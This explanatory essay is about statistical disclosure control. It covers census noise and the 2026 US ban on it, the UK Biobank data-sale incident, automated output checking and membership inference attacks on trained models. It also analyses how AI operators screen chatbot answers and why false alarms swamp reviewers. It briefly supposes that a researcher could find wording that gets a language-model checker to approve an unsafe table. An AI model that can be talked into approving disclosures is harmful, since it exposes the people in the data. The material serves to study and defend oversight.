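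Many users were angry anyway. The earlier method, swapping, had also put errors into the tables, but they were much easier to ignore. Desfontaines adds that demographers had admitted to routinely reconstructing records from older census data, a practice the noise now prevented. This suggests that reconstruction was less unusual than the debate about the Bureau's experiment implied.

The sharpest dispute was over redrawing electoral districts, which uses census counts for small areas. *Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2022) examined reconstructed data for Texas and concluded that people could still draw districts with acceptably equal populations and detect racially polarised voting.

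*Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2024) compared official 2010 figures with figures the Census Bureau produced by running the 2010 data through its 2020 system, using millions of computer-generated maps of state legislative districts. Legal thresholds can amplify the noise that the 2020 system adds. If the law allows districts to differ in population by at most 10%, a small error can move a map from 9.9% to 10.1%, and so from legal to illegal. But the paper found no support, at least for state legislatures, for Alabama's claim that differential privacy "inhibits a State's right to draw fair lines".

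*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) was more critical. It combined census data with a public list of voters and found that a person's race could be predicted as accurately with the noisy data as with the original. It argued that this should count when people weigh the costs and benefits of the noise. Like Francis's guesses from neighbours' race, though, these predictions are only inferential disclosure. The finding also helps anyone who needs such predictions to enforce voting rights. The study acknowledged that differential privacy has one advantage over secret methods, because the Bureau can publish how it generates the noise and analysts can then allow for it. But it found that analysts still lacked the methods to do so when simulating districts.

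These studies suggest that the 2020 noise did little damage to the main work of drawing state districts. They don't settle whether it harmed research on small towns or rare groups, where the same error is a larger share of the count.

### The ban on noise

Since June 2026, the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has forbidden the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistics they publish. They must prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures, merging groups or giving ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usefulness of the product. They still have a legal duty of confidentiality.

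According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't go back to the method it used in 2010. The ban presumably also covers random rounding of the kind used in New Zealand. The Bureau can still use internal files that already contain noise, as long as it doesn't add more.

The Bureau says the order responds to concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Supporters also consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*. That preference is reasonable, because readers can see that a cell is blank but can't tell when noise has changed a count from 29 to 31.

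But coarsening and suppression protect people only by removing detail, and small places lose the most. *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people, and that even county data may sometimes be hard to publish. Schools that use counts of children at each age for planning might get only counts for five-year or ten-year age bands. APDU says that even critics of the 2020 noise are worried about the order.

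Ordinary rounding also protects less well than it seems to. If an office rounds to the nearest ten, 14 becomes 10 and 15 becomes 20. A reader who knows that 14 of the other residents have diabetes, and sees a published count of 20, learns that the last resident has it too. The reader needs a lot of knowledge and some luck, but noise under differential privacy would limit what even this reader could learn. The noise can also be more accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.4 for a single count with an ε of 1, compared with about 3 for the errors from rounding to the nearest ten. That advantage disappears when many counts share the privacy budget.

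Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. That may be too strong for national and state figures, which are fairly easy to protect by merging groups, but it is more plausible for census blocks. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders said in August that they weren't discontinuing any data products. But the Bureau could keep a product and still publish it in much less detail.

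The order soon caused delays. In August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order. The one-year estimates came out on 29 October, and an analysis shared by Census State Data Centers (2026) described them as the survey's first release under the new policy. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the five-year estimates in January 2027. It expects to finish changing the survey's methods by 2029 and plans to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

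The ban doesn't cover outside researchers' reports from the federal research data centres. These reports may still use noise if they carry a disclaimer. Local officials who need detail that the public tables no longer contain may have to apply to work in one of these centres. APDU warns that this is expensive and that many rural communities have no centre within reach. If officials did work there, the centres' checkers would also have more small-area tables to compare.

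## Does checking work against someone who means harm?

Statisticians designed output checking to catch mistakes. Checkers mostly have to trust the researcher's description of a table, so a researcher who lied about whom the table covers or which records it leaves out might well get away with it.

In *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Output Statistical Disclosure Control In Remote Access Environments*, Ritchie and Elliot accept that output checking can't reliably catch someone determined to evade it, and Ritchie's later guide for checkers takes the same view. Both works rely on other precautions against that danger, such as vetting researchers before they get access, binding them by contract and logging what they do.

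Trusting researchers also saves a lot of work. If checkers had to allow for dishonest researchers, they would have to examine even regressions closely, and they would spend nearly all of that effort on people who had done nothing wrong. This trade-off seems worthwhile as long as dishonest researchers are rare and the other precautions work. In April 2026, some of those precautions turned out to have failed at UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers and had no output check as a backup.

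### Half a million records for sale

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. At first, approved researchers could download its records with names, addresses and NHS numbers removed. In 2024 it moved most research to an online platform and blocked downloads of its own data files. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results for publication. Nobody checked these files before they were downloaded. UK Biobank relied on training and on a rule against including individual participants' records.

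In June, UK Biobank (2026) published a report on how this went wrong, written by an Oversight Committee that its board had set up. On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed to say that someone was offering participants' records on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free, but three seemed to offer real records.

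The first listing advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including their diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer and obtained screenshots, which they traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data.

The third listing had so few details that UK Biobank asked an outside firm to get a sample. Analysts traced it to a project at Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher gave a similar explanation: a temporary employee, also unregistered, had got in through a registered researcher's account.

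The second listing was still unexplained in June. It included a screenshot of participant numbers that UK Biobank had supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when that project's lead researcher obtained the dataset from the seller, it turned out to be one UK Biobank had supplied to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai.

UK Biobank believes that people exported the data from its platform in all three cases. The committee warns that this account depends heavily on what the hospitals said, most of which UK Biobank couldn't verify. The Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data in earlier years, so its data may have come from those downloads instead. UK Biobank was reviewing the platform's logs back to mid-2024, but these may be incomplete.

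Alibaba removed the listings, and the committee believes nobody bought the data. It doesn't know who the sellers were working for, if anyone, or why they listed the data.

On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone. It stopped analyses that were still running and emailed 28,582 researchers to say that it hoped to reopen in early May. Collins, the chief executive, later told researchers in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that he planned a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that Collins said on 22 October that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. A users' meeting on 16 December will include an update on the staged reopening, according to University of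 Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

### What a check would have caught

The committee writes that once an output check is in place, "the occurrence of the Incident should no longer be possible."

For bulk exports like these, that is probably right. A file with a row for each of 500,000 people doesn't look like the result of a study, and any trained checker would reject it without guessing at the researcher's motives. A system designed to catch mistakes can therefore also stop crude theft. Two months before the incident, UK Biobank invited bids to build part of its planned checking system. The tender notice, *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), lists reducing both "advertent and inadvertent" breaches as one aim.

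The committee's confidence is less convincing for small thefts. A researcher who wants one fact about one well-known participant needs very little data, and if they lied about what that data showed, a checker could easily mistake it for an ordinary result. Output checking can greatly limit how much data a dishonest researcher takes, but it can't guarantee that they take none.

The new checks on exports also do nothing about data that have already left, so they could not stop someone from selling an old copy. Between 2012 and mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects received copies of participants' records. In April 2026, about 1,200 unfinished projects still held such copies. About 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted theirs, and about 200 others had exemptions from the 2024 ban on downloads.

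Many leaks from these copies seem to be accidents. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have published participants' data with it. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, counts hundreds of public leaks in the past year, compared with three listings on Xianyu. This supports the statisticians' decision to focus on mistakes, though the comparison is a bit unfair because people who steal data usually try to hide it.

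It isn't clear how much harm any of these leaks did. Rocher points out that two facts about a participant can be enough to find that person in leaked data, as the Guardian showed. UK Biobank replies that the participant in the Guardian's example had cooperated, and that it knows of no case in which an outsider identified someone without such help. It also concedes that a motivated person could identify a participant by combining its data with other sources, though not easily.

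### The criticism of UK Biobank's safeguards

Some critics had noticed the missing check before anyone offered the data for sale. In March 2026 medConfidential, a British group that campaigns on medical confidentiality, wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". The group added that nobody independent had assessed whether the platform met the Five Safes.

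UK Biobank said it followed that framework, but under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications, which happens after the results have left. This review can show whether researchers did the work they had described, but it comes too late to keep anything confidential.

*Trust without safeguards* calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services. It argues that researchers aren't experts in disclosure risk, so mature services have someone else review researchers' outputs, while UK Biobank left confidentiality largely to the researchers. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, similarly argue that UK Biobank relied more on contracts than on technical controls, but they place less of the blame on UK Biobank itself. The UK has around 100 secure environments for health data and no mandatory standards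 for them, so each institution sets its own basic protections. Jefferson and Smith want these environments to be independently accredited.

In its defence, UK Biobank points out that in 2012 downloading was the normal way to share research data, and the kind of platform that other services now use didn't exist. By 2024 it had tens of thousands of users, and it judged that checking all their outputs by hand would take too many staff. It was already planning an automated system when the listings appeared. These are fair reasons for not having a complete system, but they don't really explain why it allowed unchecked exports in the meantime. Since April its response has been to reopen without any downloads. It could have considered this earlier, though researchers would have objected strongly.

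### Vetting, logs and sanctions

If output checking relies on other precautions to stop dishonest researchers, those precautions have to work. UK Biobank had many. It approved only institutions with a record of genuine health research, checked researchers' backgrounds and used software to screen them for international sanctions. Each institution signed a contract that banned it from selling or sharing the data, and confirmed every year that it was complying.

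UK Biobank had approved the hospitals and the account holders, but it had never assessed the postgraduate or the temporary employee who, according to their hospitals, exported the data through those accounts. The committee doesn't say whether the account holders knew. If they shared their logins willingly, stricter background checks would have made little difference, because the people using the accounts would not have been checked.

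Monitoring didn't reveal the problem either. The company that runs the platform looks for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after it has happened. UK Biobank also pays a firm to search the internet for its data, and none of its controls detected the listings. The independent risk expert the committee appointed concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have known. Its records were much more useful once it did know, since analysts could trace data to a particular project from a screenshot. The ability to trace leaks probably also deters people, but only those who think someone will notice the leak.

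UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the listings, although it may reconsider the ban on the two involved in the unexplained case. The UK's data protection regulator is looking into whether anyone committed a crime. In the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026), one MP heard that the institutions had lost access and asked "is that it?" and what other sanctions were available.

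Banning a whole hospital punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong, but it also gives every other hospital a reason to watch how its staff use their accounts. A ban probably matters less to a temporary employee who was about to leave. UK Biobank would also find it hard to take legal action against someone in another country, and no penalty can bring back a file that others have copied.

Only one of the committee's nine recommendations would stop people from taking participants' records off the platform. Another is to make researchers delete the copies they already hold, and to audit whether they have. The committee also wants a review of how UK Biobank grants and oversees access, with tougher sanctions for misuse, and a new security team to look for misuse and for data exposed online. It recommends an outside review of the organisation's computer security and new research into how easily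 someone could identify participants, especially with the latest AI models. The remaining three recommendations are to tell the board about an incident within 24 hours, to be able to contact all participants on the same day, and to reconsider how much risk the board will accept.

This range of measures is sensible, given that so many precautions failed together. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, draws a similar lesson from the incident, arguing that oversight has to continue after a service approves a project, in proportion to the risk. Rocher would go further and have researchers send their code to the data, as they do on OpenSAFELY, so that they never handle the records directly and have far fewer chances to steal them.

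The burden of these measures falls mostly on honest researchers. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that the recommendations were perhaps unnecessarily strong. Developing a new way to analyse scans can take months of computing, which she said isn't feasible on the platform, so this work would stop if UK Biobank ended the exemptions. PhD students had already been stuck for weeks. John Danesh of the University of Cambridge, who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, said that delayed discoveries also harm patients, though nobody can tell which ones.

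### When most users are strangers

UK Biobank knew who employed its researchers and had contracts with those employers. The operator of a public chatbot may know only a user's email address, so it can't rely on vetting and contracts to deal with dishonest users, and its screen has to do so instead.

Checking against people who mean harm gets harder as the number of users grows. If one user in 10,000 meant harm, that would be about three of the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed, but 10,000 of 100 million chatbot users, each of whom could try many times a day. An error that a checker might make once in several years could then happen every day.

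An operator can reduce the problem by finding out who some of its users are and relaxing the screen only for them. OpenAI has announced two programmes of this kind. The first, which it described when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, is for companies and government bodies that work in the life sciences. OpenAI considers what each applicant wants to do and how good its biosafety and security controls are. For those it approves, the model answers detailed biology questions that could serve good or bad purposes, but still refuses to help with weapons. Customers may not resell the access.

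The second programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is easier to enter. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. This suits computer security, where defenders have to look for the same flaws as attackers, and many defenders work alone or in small firms. Users still have to follow OpenAI's ordinary rules, which forbid, for example, stealing data or testing systems without permission.

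The life-science programme resembles UK Biobank's arrangements quite closely, since both approve an institution and a purpose and then bind the institution by contract. The cyber programme depends more on identity. Knowing someone's name makes a ban harder to escape and gives the police a lead, though it doesn't reveal what the person intends.

Verified access could also help with false refusals. If the nurse who asked about a dangerous dose could prove once, in advance, that she is a nurse, she could get her answer during the same shift. A programme open only to institutions wouldn't help her unless her hospital joined, and it would exclude independent researchers.

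OpenAI announced both programmes before it could have had results from them, so the announcements describe the conditions for entry but not whether they keep out the right people. UK Biobank's experience suggests that an operator needs to check who is using an account from day to day, as well as who opened it. A shared login would be worse in a verified-access programme than on an ordinary chatbot, because it would give an unverified person the weaker screen. The operator also can't take a low number of bans as proof that the programme works, since UK Biobank learned about the listings only because a stranger wrote in.

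Unlike UK Biobank, which let files leave without looking inside, AI operators can keep every question and answer, subject to their privacy commitments, and search them later for signs of misuse. This helps them find and ban a dishonest user, but only after the user has read the answer.

Verifying users does much less to protect private information. A violent former partner who wants a home address can pass an identity check under his own name and may well have a respectable job.

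## How much of the checking can be automated?

At its busiest, the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory received 2,500 release requests a year, or about ten every working day. One member of staff was on duty to check them, and generally met the target of finishing the whole day's requests in half an hour. A request usually contained several regressions and a couple of tables, though one had more than fifty graphs. At that pace, a year's checking took about 125 hours, less than four weeks of one person's time.

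The laboratory could work this fast because it had strict thresholds and trained researchers, and because regressions needed hardly any scrutiny. Researchers also needed a further clearance before publishing, which gave the checkers a second chance to catch a mistake. But three minutes per request leaves little time to search for an earlier table that someone could subtract from the new one.

Other services can be much slower. Researchers at some facilities wait ten days for results, although checking a single output should take minutes, according to the *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) from SACRO, a British project to automate part of the work. The delay comes from the number of requests and the usual practice of having two people check each one.

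### Sorting requests by familiarity

Alves and Ritchie argue that a service can save effort by handling familiar requests differently from unfamiliar ones. They borrow four labels from operations management, where planners use them to separate steady orders from one-off jobs. Alves and Ritchie estimated the shares in the table from their own experience.

| Type | Share of requests | Example | Who should handle it |
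|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 80–90% | A regression, or a small table above the threshold | Software, or staff who can recognise the output and follow rules |
| Repeaters | 10–20% | A graph, or a table below the threshold for which the researcher wants an exception | Staff who know the data and understand disclosure in practice |
| Strangers | 1–2% | A statistic the service has never seen | A specialist, who also writes guidance for next time |
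| Aliens | No estimate | A file of individual records, or video | Managers, who decide whether the service should release such things at all |

By these estimates, a service as busy as the laboratory would get 250 to 500 repeaters and 25 to 50 strangers a year. When someone submits a heat map for the first time, a specialist might class all later ones as runners. Box plots would become repeaters, probably because they can show individual extreme values. Aliens don't require statistical skill. Alves and Ritchie compare them to a bank customer who wants to open an account in a pet's name.

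The researcher partly controls which type her output belongs to. If she submits a table with a cell count of two and doesn't ask for an exception, the table is a runner, because anyone can apply the threshold and reject it. If she does ask for one, the same table becomes a repeater and someone has to think about it. Software can therefore handle simple rejections as well as simple approvals, and people only have to consider the failed tables for which a researcher asks for an exception.

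This way of sorting can miss differencing, though. The diabetes counts for the school catchment and for the ward with one extra farmhouse would both look like runners, because each is a simple table with large numbers. Alves and Ritchie class linked tables as repeaters, but a checker can do that only if she knows the tables are linked.

### Checks that run during the analysis

Software for protecting tables has long existed, but in 2020 Alves and Ritchie reported that staff still checked even the routine outputs, called runners, by hand because it was faster. Preen, Albashir and colleagues suggest a reason in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*. The older programs require someone to write a technical description of each table first, which is worthwhile for a statistics office that publishes the same tables every year, but not for a researcher who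 creates a new one every few minutes.

ACRO runs the checks while the researcher is still working. It began as a prototype for the EU's statistics office, and the SACRO project (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) turned it into a free toolkit for Python, R and Stata, the main languages researchers use. The researcher puts "acro" in front of her usual command, and ACRO produces the table and tests every cell against limits set by the data service. The defaults are a threshold of ten, a p-ratio of 10%, and a 90% limit on the combined share of the two largest contributors. For regressions, ACRO requires at least ten residual degrees of freedom.

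One example is a table of average grant income for four types of grant in each of six years. One type has too few contributors in every year, and another fails the p-ratio test in 2010, so 7 of the 24 cells fail. The researcher sees immediately which test each of these cells failed. She can let ACRO blank them out, redesign the table, or keep the table as it is and ask for an exception.

If a researcher blanks out cells in a table with totals, ACRO leaves the records behind those cells out of the totals. A reader then can't recover a hidden figure by subtracting the others from the total. But the total no longer covers everyone, and a reader who finds the full total in another table can still do the subtraction.

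ACRO doesn't check for differencing, in which comparing two outputs reveals information about an individual. Preen and colleagues explain that services often lack clear rules on differencing, and that ACRO checks each output only as the researcher produces it. To compare outputs afterwards, somebody would have to find the earlier ones and supply much more information about them. The team is working on a way to flag possible differencing within a single session. This could catch a researcher who reports a village's average income with and without its highest earner, but not two researchers on separate projects who each report one of those averages.

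When the researcher finishes, ACRO prompts her to justify every output that failed. The software accepts any text, including "Trust me, I'm a professor!" in the paper's demonstration, so a person has to judge whether the reason is good enough. The checker opens the results in a viewer, which marks the failing cells in red, and approves or rejects each output.

People also have to release safe output that the software flags. By default, ACRO treats every empty cell as a possible disclosure, so it would flag even a cell that had to be empty, such as the one in Ritchie's minimum-wage table.

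A "pass" from ACRO means only that an output has met the minimum checks that staff would otherwise do by hand, not that it is certified as safe. DataSHIELD, another free system, uses no human checkers. Researchers never see the data and can use only a restricted set of commands, but Preen and colleagues point out that its rules allow maximums, minimums and empty cells, all of which a trained checker would usually question.

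Health data services in Scotland, England and Wales are among those deploying SACRO. Preen and colleagues expect it to make checking faster and more consistent. That seems likely for runners, but their paper describes the tools without measuring how much time they save or how many mistakes they prevent.

### What services should demand of the software

The consensus statement says that a service using this kind of automation should keep people involved, train them to use the software and give them clear written guidance. It also says that secure research environments across the UK should test a system thoroughly on varied data before anyone adopts it. Each service may decide how much risk to accept, including by choosing how many people check an output after the software has. Some could therefore drop the second checker for low-risk outputs.

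The statement also recommends that services monitor the error rates of both people and machines. It suggests recording incidents or counting how often the first checker stops an output. These figures are easy to collect, but neither measures how many disclosures every checker missed. Automation may make such misses more likely. If nine outputs in ten arrive with a "pass" and turn out to be fine, a checker has little reason to look closely at the next one, much as a second checker may rely too heavily on the first.

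A service could test its checking by planting revealing tables among the real requests and counting how many get through. Ritchie and Elliot proposed a similar exercise, in which "ethical hackers" would try to extract information from both real and invented outputs. They also suggested that facilities audit each other's releases.

SACRO doesn't count its current software as AI, because the software applies rules that people can read. According to the statement, later versions might use AI, and services should consider public concerns about it. The project's review of earlier research found that people generally want an explanation for an AI decision if a human would have explained the same decision. Human checkers give reasons when they refuse an output, so an AI checker would have to do so too.

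A language model would probably be most useful for the repeaters, where a checker has to read the researcher's explanation and apply some knowledge of the world. It might recognise, for example, that a cell was bound to be empty. One test would be to give a model the exam for output checkers, including the saturated regression that the vast majority of human candidates missed. Even if the model scored well, a researcher might find wording that gets it to approve a cell of two, which a fixed threshold of ten would always reject, and the same wording might then work every time.

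### UK Biobank's traffic lights

UK Biobank wants to automate far more than SACRO does. It let researchers export files unchecked until the data sale of April 2026. In its February tender, it reported more than 20,000 publications based on its data, including 5,000 in the previous year, and concluded that manual checking was "neither desirable nor feasible".

The laboratory's record makes that less obvious. If each of the 5,000 publications needed five requests, there would be 25,000 requests a year. At three minutes each, checking them would take 1,250 hours, less than one full-time job. If two people each spent half an hour on every request, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time jobs. UK Biobank's files are probably larger and harder to read than the laboratory's, so the second estimate may be closer, and demand is growing. But even then, the main obstacle to employing 15 checkers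 would be the cost.

The planned system has two parts. The first scans each file for sensitive information, using readable rules and adjustable thresholds, and scores how much the file could disclose. The second scores the researcher's credibility from their record with UK Biobank and on its platform. The system then rates the file red (fail), amber (unclear) or green (pass). People review the amber files, which implies that a green rating is enough for a file to be released without human review, whereas a "pass" from ACRO is deliberately not enough.

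The tender is ambiguous about what the researcher's score affects. In one passage, the score determines how people review amber files. In another, the system combines it with the file's score to set the colour, so a file that would be amber from a newcomer might be green from an experienced researcher. The quality of the file scanner counted for 25% of a bidder's marks and the researcher score for 10%, which suggests that UK Biobank considers the scanner more important.

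According to its *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform*, UK Biobank met possible suppliers of an output checking system in September 2025, partly because it might need one to obtain official certification and keep receiving health records. UK Biobank (2026) reports that the incident has sped up the work. It chose a supplier on 22 May and published the contract details on 28 August (UK Biobank, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner*, 2026).

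People will have to do the checking after all until the automated system is ready. Collins told researchers that a manual check with limited capacity would start later in 2026, and that an automated check should let them take out all their results by early 2027. The University of Manchester says the users' meeting on 16 December is due to cover what researchers can take off the platform.

The timetable leaves only about half a year between the contract and the launch, which is short for building the automated system and testing it as thoroughly as the consensus statement recommends. The manual check could help with the testing, because its decisions would show which colour the software should have given each file. The design may also have changed since the tender, as UK Biobank has listed a review of the system's specification among its actions.

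### Should a good record earn lighter checks?

Some services already treat researchers differently based on how much they trust them. Ritchie and Elliot considered fewer checks for senior researchers, or for those with a good reputation among checkers, but rejected the idea. In their experience, senior researchers weren't reliably more careful, and junior ones often took up safe habits more readily. Long experience makes mistakes less likely but doesn't prevent them, and mistakes are by far the most common reason for refusing an output.

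They also thought that experienced researchers did not need a separate class. Researchers who have learned what checkers accept will submit outputs that are easy to check, and will get them back quickly under the same rules as everyone else. Dividing researchers into classes could also discourage them from sharing what they know.

These objections apply to UK Biobank's score if a high score means less scrutiny. An average that reveals a footballer's salary reveals just as much if a careful researcher calculated it. The score could also mislead checkers about who is asking. In the two cases where hospitals said that someone had used another person's login, a score would have reflected the account holder's record instead of the actual user's.

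Using the score to increase scrutiny is easier to justify. Ritchie and Elliot advised services that fear deliberate misuse to examine logs and program code, because a dishonest researcher can disguise an output. Lowering the score when an account behaves strangely would put that advice into practice. UK Biobank also has far too many users for its staff to know them personally, as the laboratory's checkers could. It could send a green file to a person for checking if the user's score is low, but never change an amber file to green because the score is high. Newcomers might then wait longer, but a good reputation wouldn't help anyone get a revealing table released.

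Checking a random sample of outputs avoids judging people. Green and colleagues report that a few services do this, or limit how much a researcher can take out, and that nobody knows how well it works. They consider it sensible where staff are very scarce. If a service checked one output in ten, it would release nine out of ten revealing tables unchecked. Random checks are therefore better for encouraging care and measuring how often researchers make mistakes than for stopping any particular disclosure.

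### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

The operator of a popular AI service can't have people read every answer before it goes out. It can have them review the answers its automated screen flags, but how useful that review is depends heavily on how rare harmful answers are.

Suppose that 10 in every million answers are harmful. The screen catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. For each million answers, this gives

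true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one flag in 106 is right, even though the screen judges 99.9% of all answers correctly. In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are harmful (the base rate), *c* is the share of those that the screen catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

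The same screen would work very well in the ONS's laboratory. Suppose 5% of its 2,500 yearly requests deserved refusal, which is roughly the share staff believed they refused. The screen would correctly flag about 119 of those 125 requests and wrongly flag about 2 of the other 2,375, so 98% of its flags would be right and a checker could take each one seriously. A reviewer of AI answers would find that nearly every flag was a mistake, and might well start dismissing flags without much thought, including some that were correct.

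At three minutes a flag, reviewing the flags from a million answers would take about 50 hours, or roughly five hours for every harmful answer found. A service that gave 100 million answers a day would need more than 650 people reviewing flags every day. Each day they would read about 100,000 harmless exchanges, some of them very personal, which is itself a loss of privacy.

Even if the screen caught all ten harmful answers instead of 9.5, about 99% of its flags would still be wrong. To make half of them right, the operator would have to reduce false flags from one in 1,000 harmless answers to about one in 100,000. Raising the score at which the screen flags an answer could achieve this, but the screen would then miss more harmful answers.

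A second, slower screen can help by rechecking what the first one flags. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about nine true alarms and one false one. More false alarms would remain in practice, because two screens will often wrongly flag the same harmless answers. If the second screen wrongly confirmed 10% of the false alarms, reviewers would get about 100 false alarms with nine true ones. That would still be a great improvement, since they could read them all in under six hours.

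Reviewers who read only flagged answers can't find the harmful ones that the screen missed. In this example, the screen misses one harmful answer for every two million answers it checks. If the operator had people read 10,000 unflagged answers at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. A statistics service can learn something by rechecking a sample of its cleared outputs, because mistakes there are probably much more common. An AI operator has to test its screen with harmful answers it has prepared itself, and hope that they resemble the real ones.

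Reviewers usually can't help the person waiting for an answer, either, because the screen has to act before anyone reads the flag. The operator must choose between withholding every flagged answer, including roughly 1,000 harmless ones, and letting the harmful ones through until someone reviews them. Withholding seems right if one harmful answer could contribute to many deaths. For milder harms, withholding 1,000 harmless answers to stop nine or ten harmful ones may not be justified.

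People's time is probably better spent on disputed refusals and on new kinds of request, where one decision can settle many later cases. Accounts that the screen flags repeatedly are also worth reviewing, though some may belong to harmless users whose questions often trigger false flags. A toxicologist might get three in a morning. If false flags were spread at random, a harmless user who asked 20 questions would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting three.

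## How is a trained model checked before release?

A researcher who trains a model to predict which patients will return to hospital usually wants to take it out of the secure research environment, because hospitals can't use it there. She sends the output checker a file of numbers, most of them weights, which the training software adjusted until the model's predictions fit the patients' records. Even a small neural network can have thousands of weights, and none represents a group of patients the checker could count.

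The file may also contain things the researcher never thought about. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, say these can include variable names, the state of the training software and, for some kinds of model, actual records. A nearest-neighbour model predicts by finding the old cases most like a new one, so it has to store the old cases, and a support vector machine has to store some of them. A researcher could easily export patients' records this way without realising it. In interviews with 20 secure research environments, the team found none with a mature process for checking such files.

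Some models are similar enough to a table for the older checks to work. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 70, until each patient lands in a final group called a leaf. Preen and Smith (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* that leaves divide patients as the cells of a table do, so a checker can apply a threshold to each leaf. But researchers often combine hundreds of trees into a "forest". A patient might share a leaf with 20 others in every tree and still be the only person in all of those leaves, and there are too many combinations of leaves to check by hand.

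Preen and Smith also adapt the rules for regressions and class disclosure. Under the usual rule for regressions, a neural network with 20,000 weights would need at least 20,010 patients. Class disclosure arises if the model gives any patient almost no chance of some outcome, where the limit would be 10/5,000, or 0.2%, for a threshold of ten and 5,000 patients. Many useful models would probably break one of these rules, but breaking them doesn't show that anyone could learn something about a patient. Checkers test for that by attacking the model themselves.

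### Was this patient in the training data?

The usual attack is membership inference, a test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models often make more confident predictions about records they were trained on. The attacker needs that record, or most of it, and a way to get predictions from the model.

Finding out that someone's record was used to train a model can reveal something private about them, even to a person who already has the record. The GRAIMATTER project, which studied how to release models safely, gives two examples in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). If a model predicts the outcome of cancer treatment, everyone in its training data had cancer. If researchers train a model to help drug users at risk of insolvency, an employment agency could use it to find out which job applicants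 were in the study, and turn them down.

One of the strongest versions is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The tester trains many reference models on similar data, some with a certain patient's record and some without, and compares how well each kind predicts her outcome. The test then calculates

Λ = p(error on her record | record used) / p(error on her record | record not used)

where the error is the released model's own. A large Λ suggests that her record was in the training data.

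Suppose that reference models trained with a patient's record give her actual outcome a probability of about 95%, while those trained without it give about 60%. If the model awaiting release gives 94%, it was very probably trained on her record. For a patient who resembles thousands of others, the figures might be 90% and 89%, too close for the test to show whether the record was used. Unusual patients are therefore the most exposed, as they are in statistical tables.

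A related attack tries to fill in a missing detail. In another GRAIMATTER example, an attacker knows that a member of parliament is a 62-year-old smoker with diabetes and asthma. The attacker tries different values in a model trained at the local hospital and finds that the politician is probably overweight, with slightly high blood pressure. But a good model might allow the same guess about any 62-year-old with that history. This would be only inferential disclosure, so a checker needs to know whether the attack works better on people in the training data than on people outside it.

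### The patients an average hides

To run either test, the checker needs records that the researcher didn't use. Suppose the checker has 1,000 training records and 1,000 similar ones that staff held back, and membership inference gives these results.

| | Flagged as training data | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 10 | 990 |
| Held-back records | 1 | 999 |

The true positive rate is the share of training records that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of the others that it flags by mistake:

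true positive rate = 10 / 1,000 = 1%

false positive rate = 1 / 1,000 = 0.1%

accuracy = (10 + 999) / 2,000 = 50.45%

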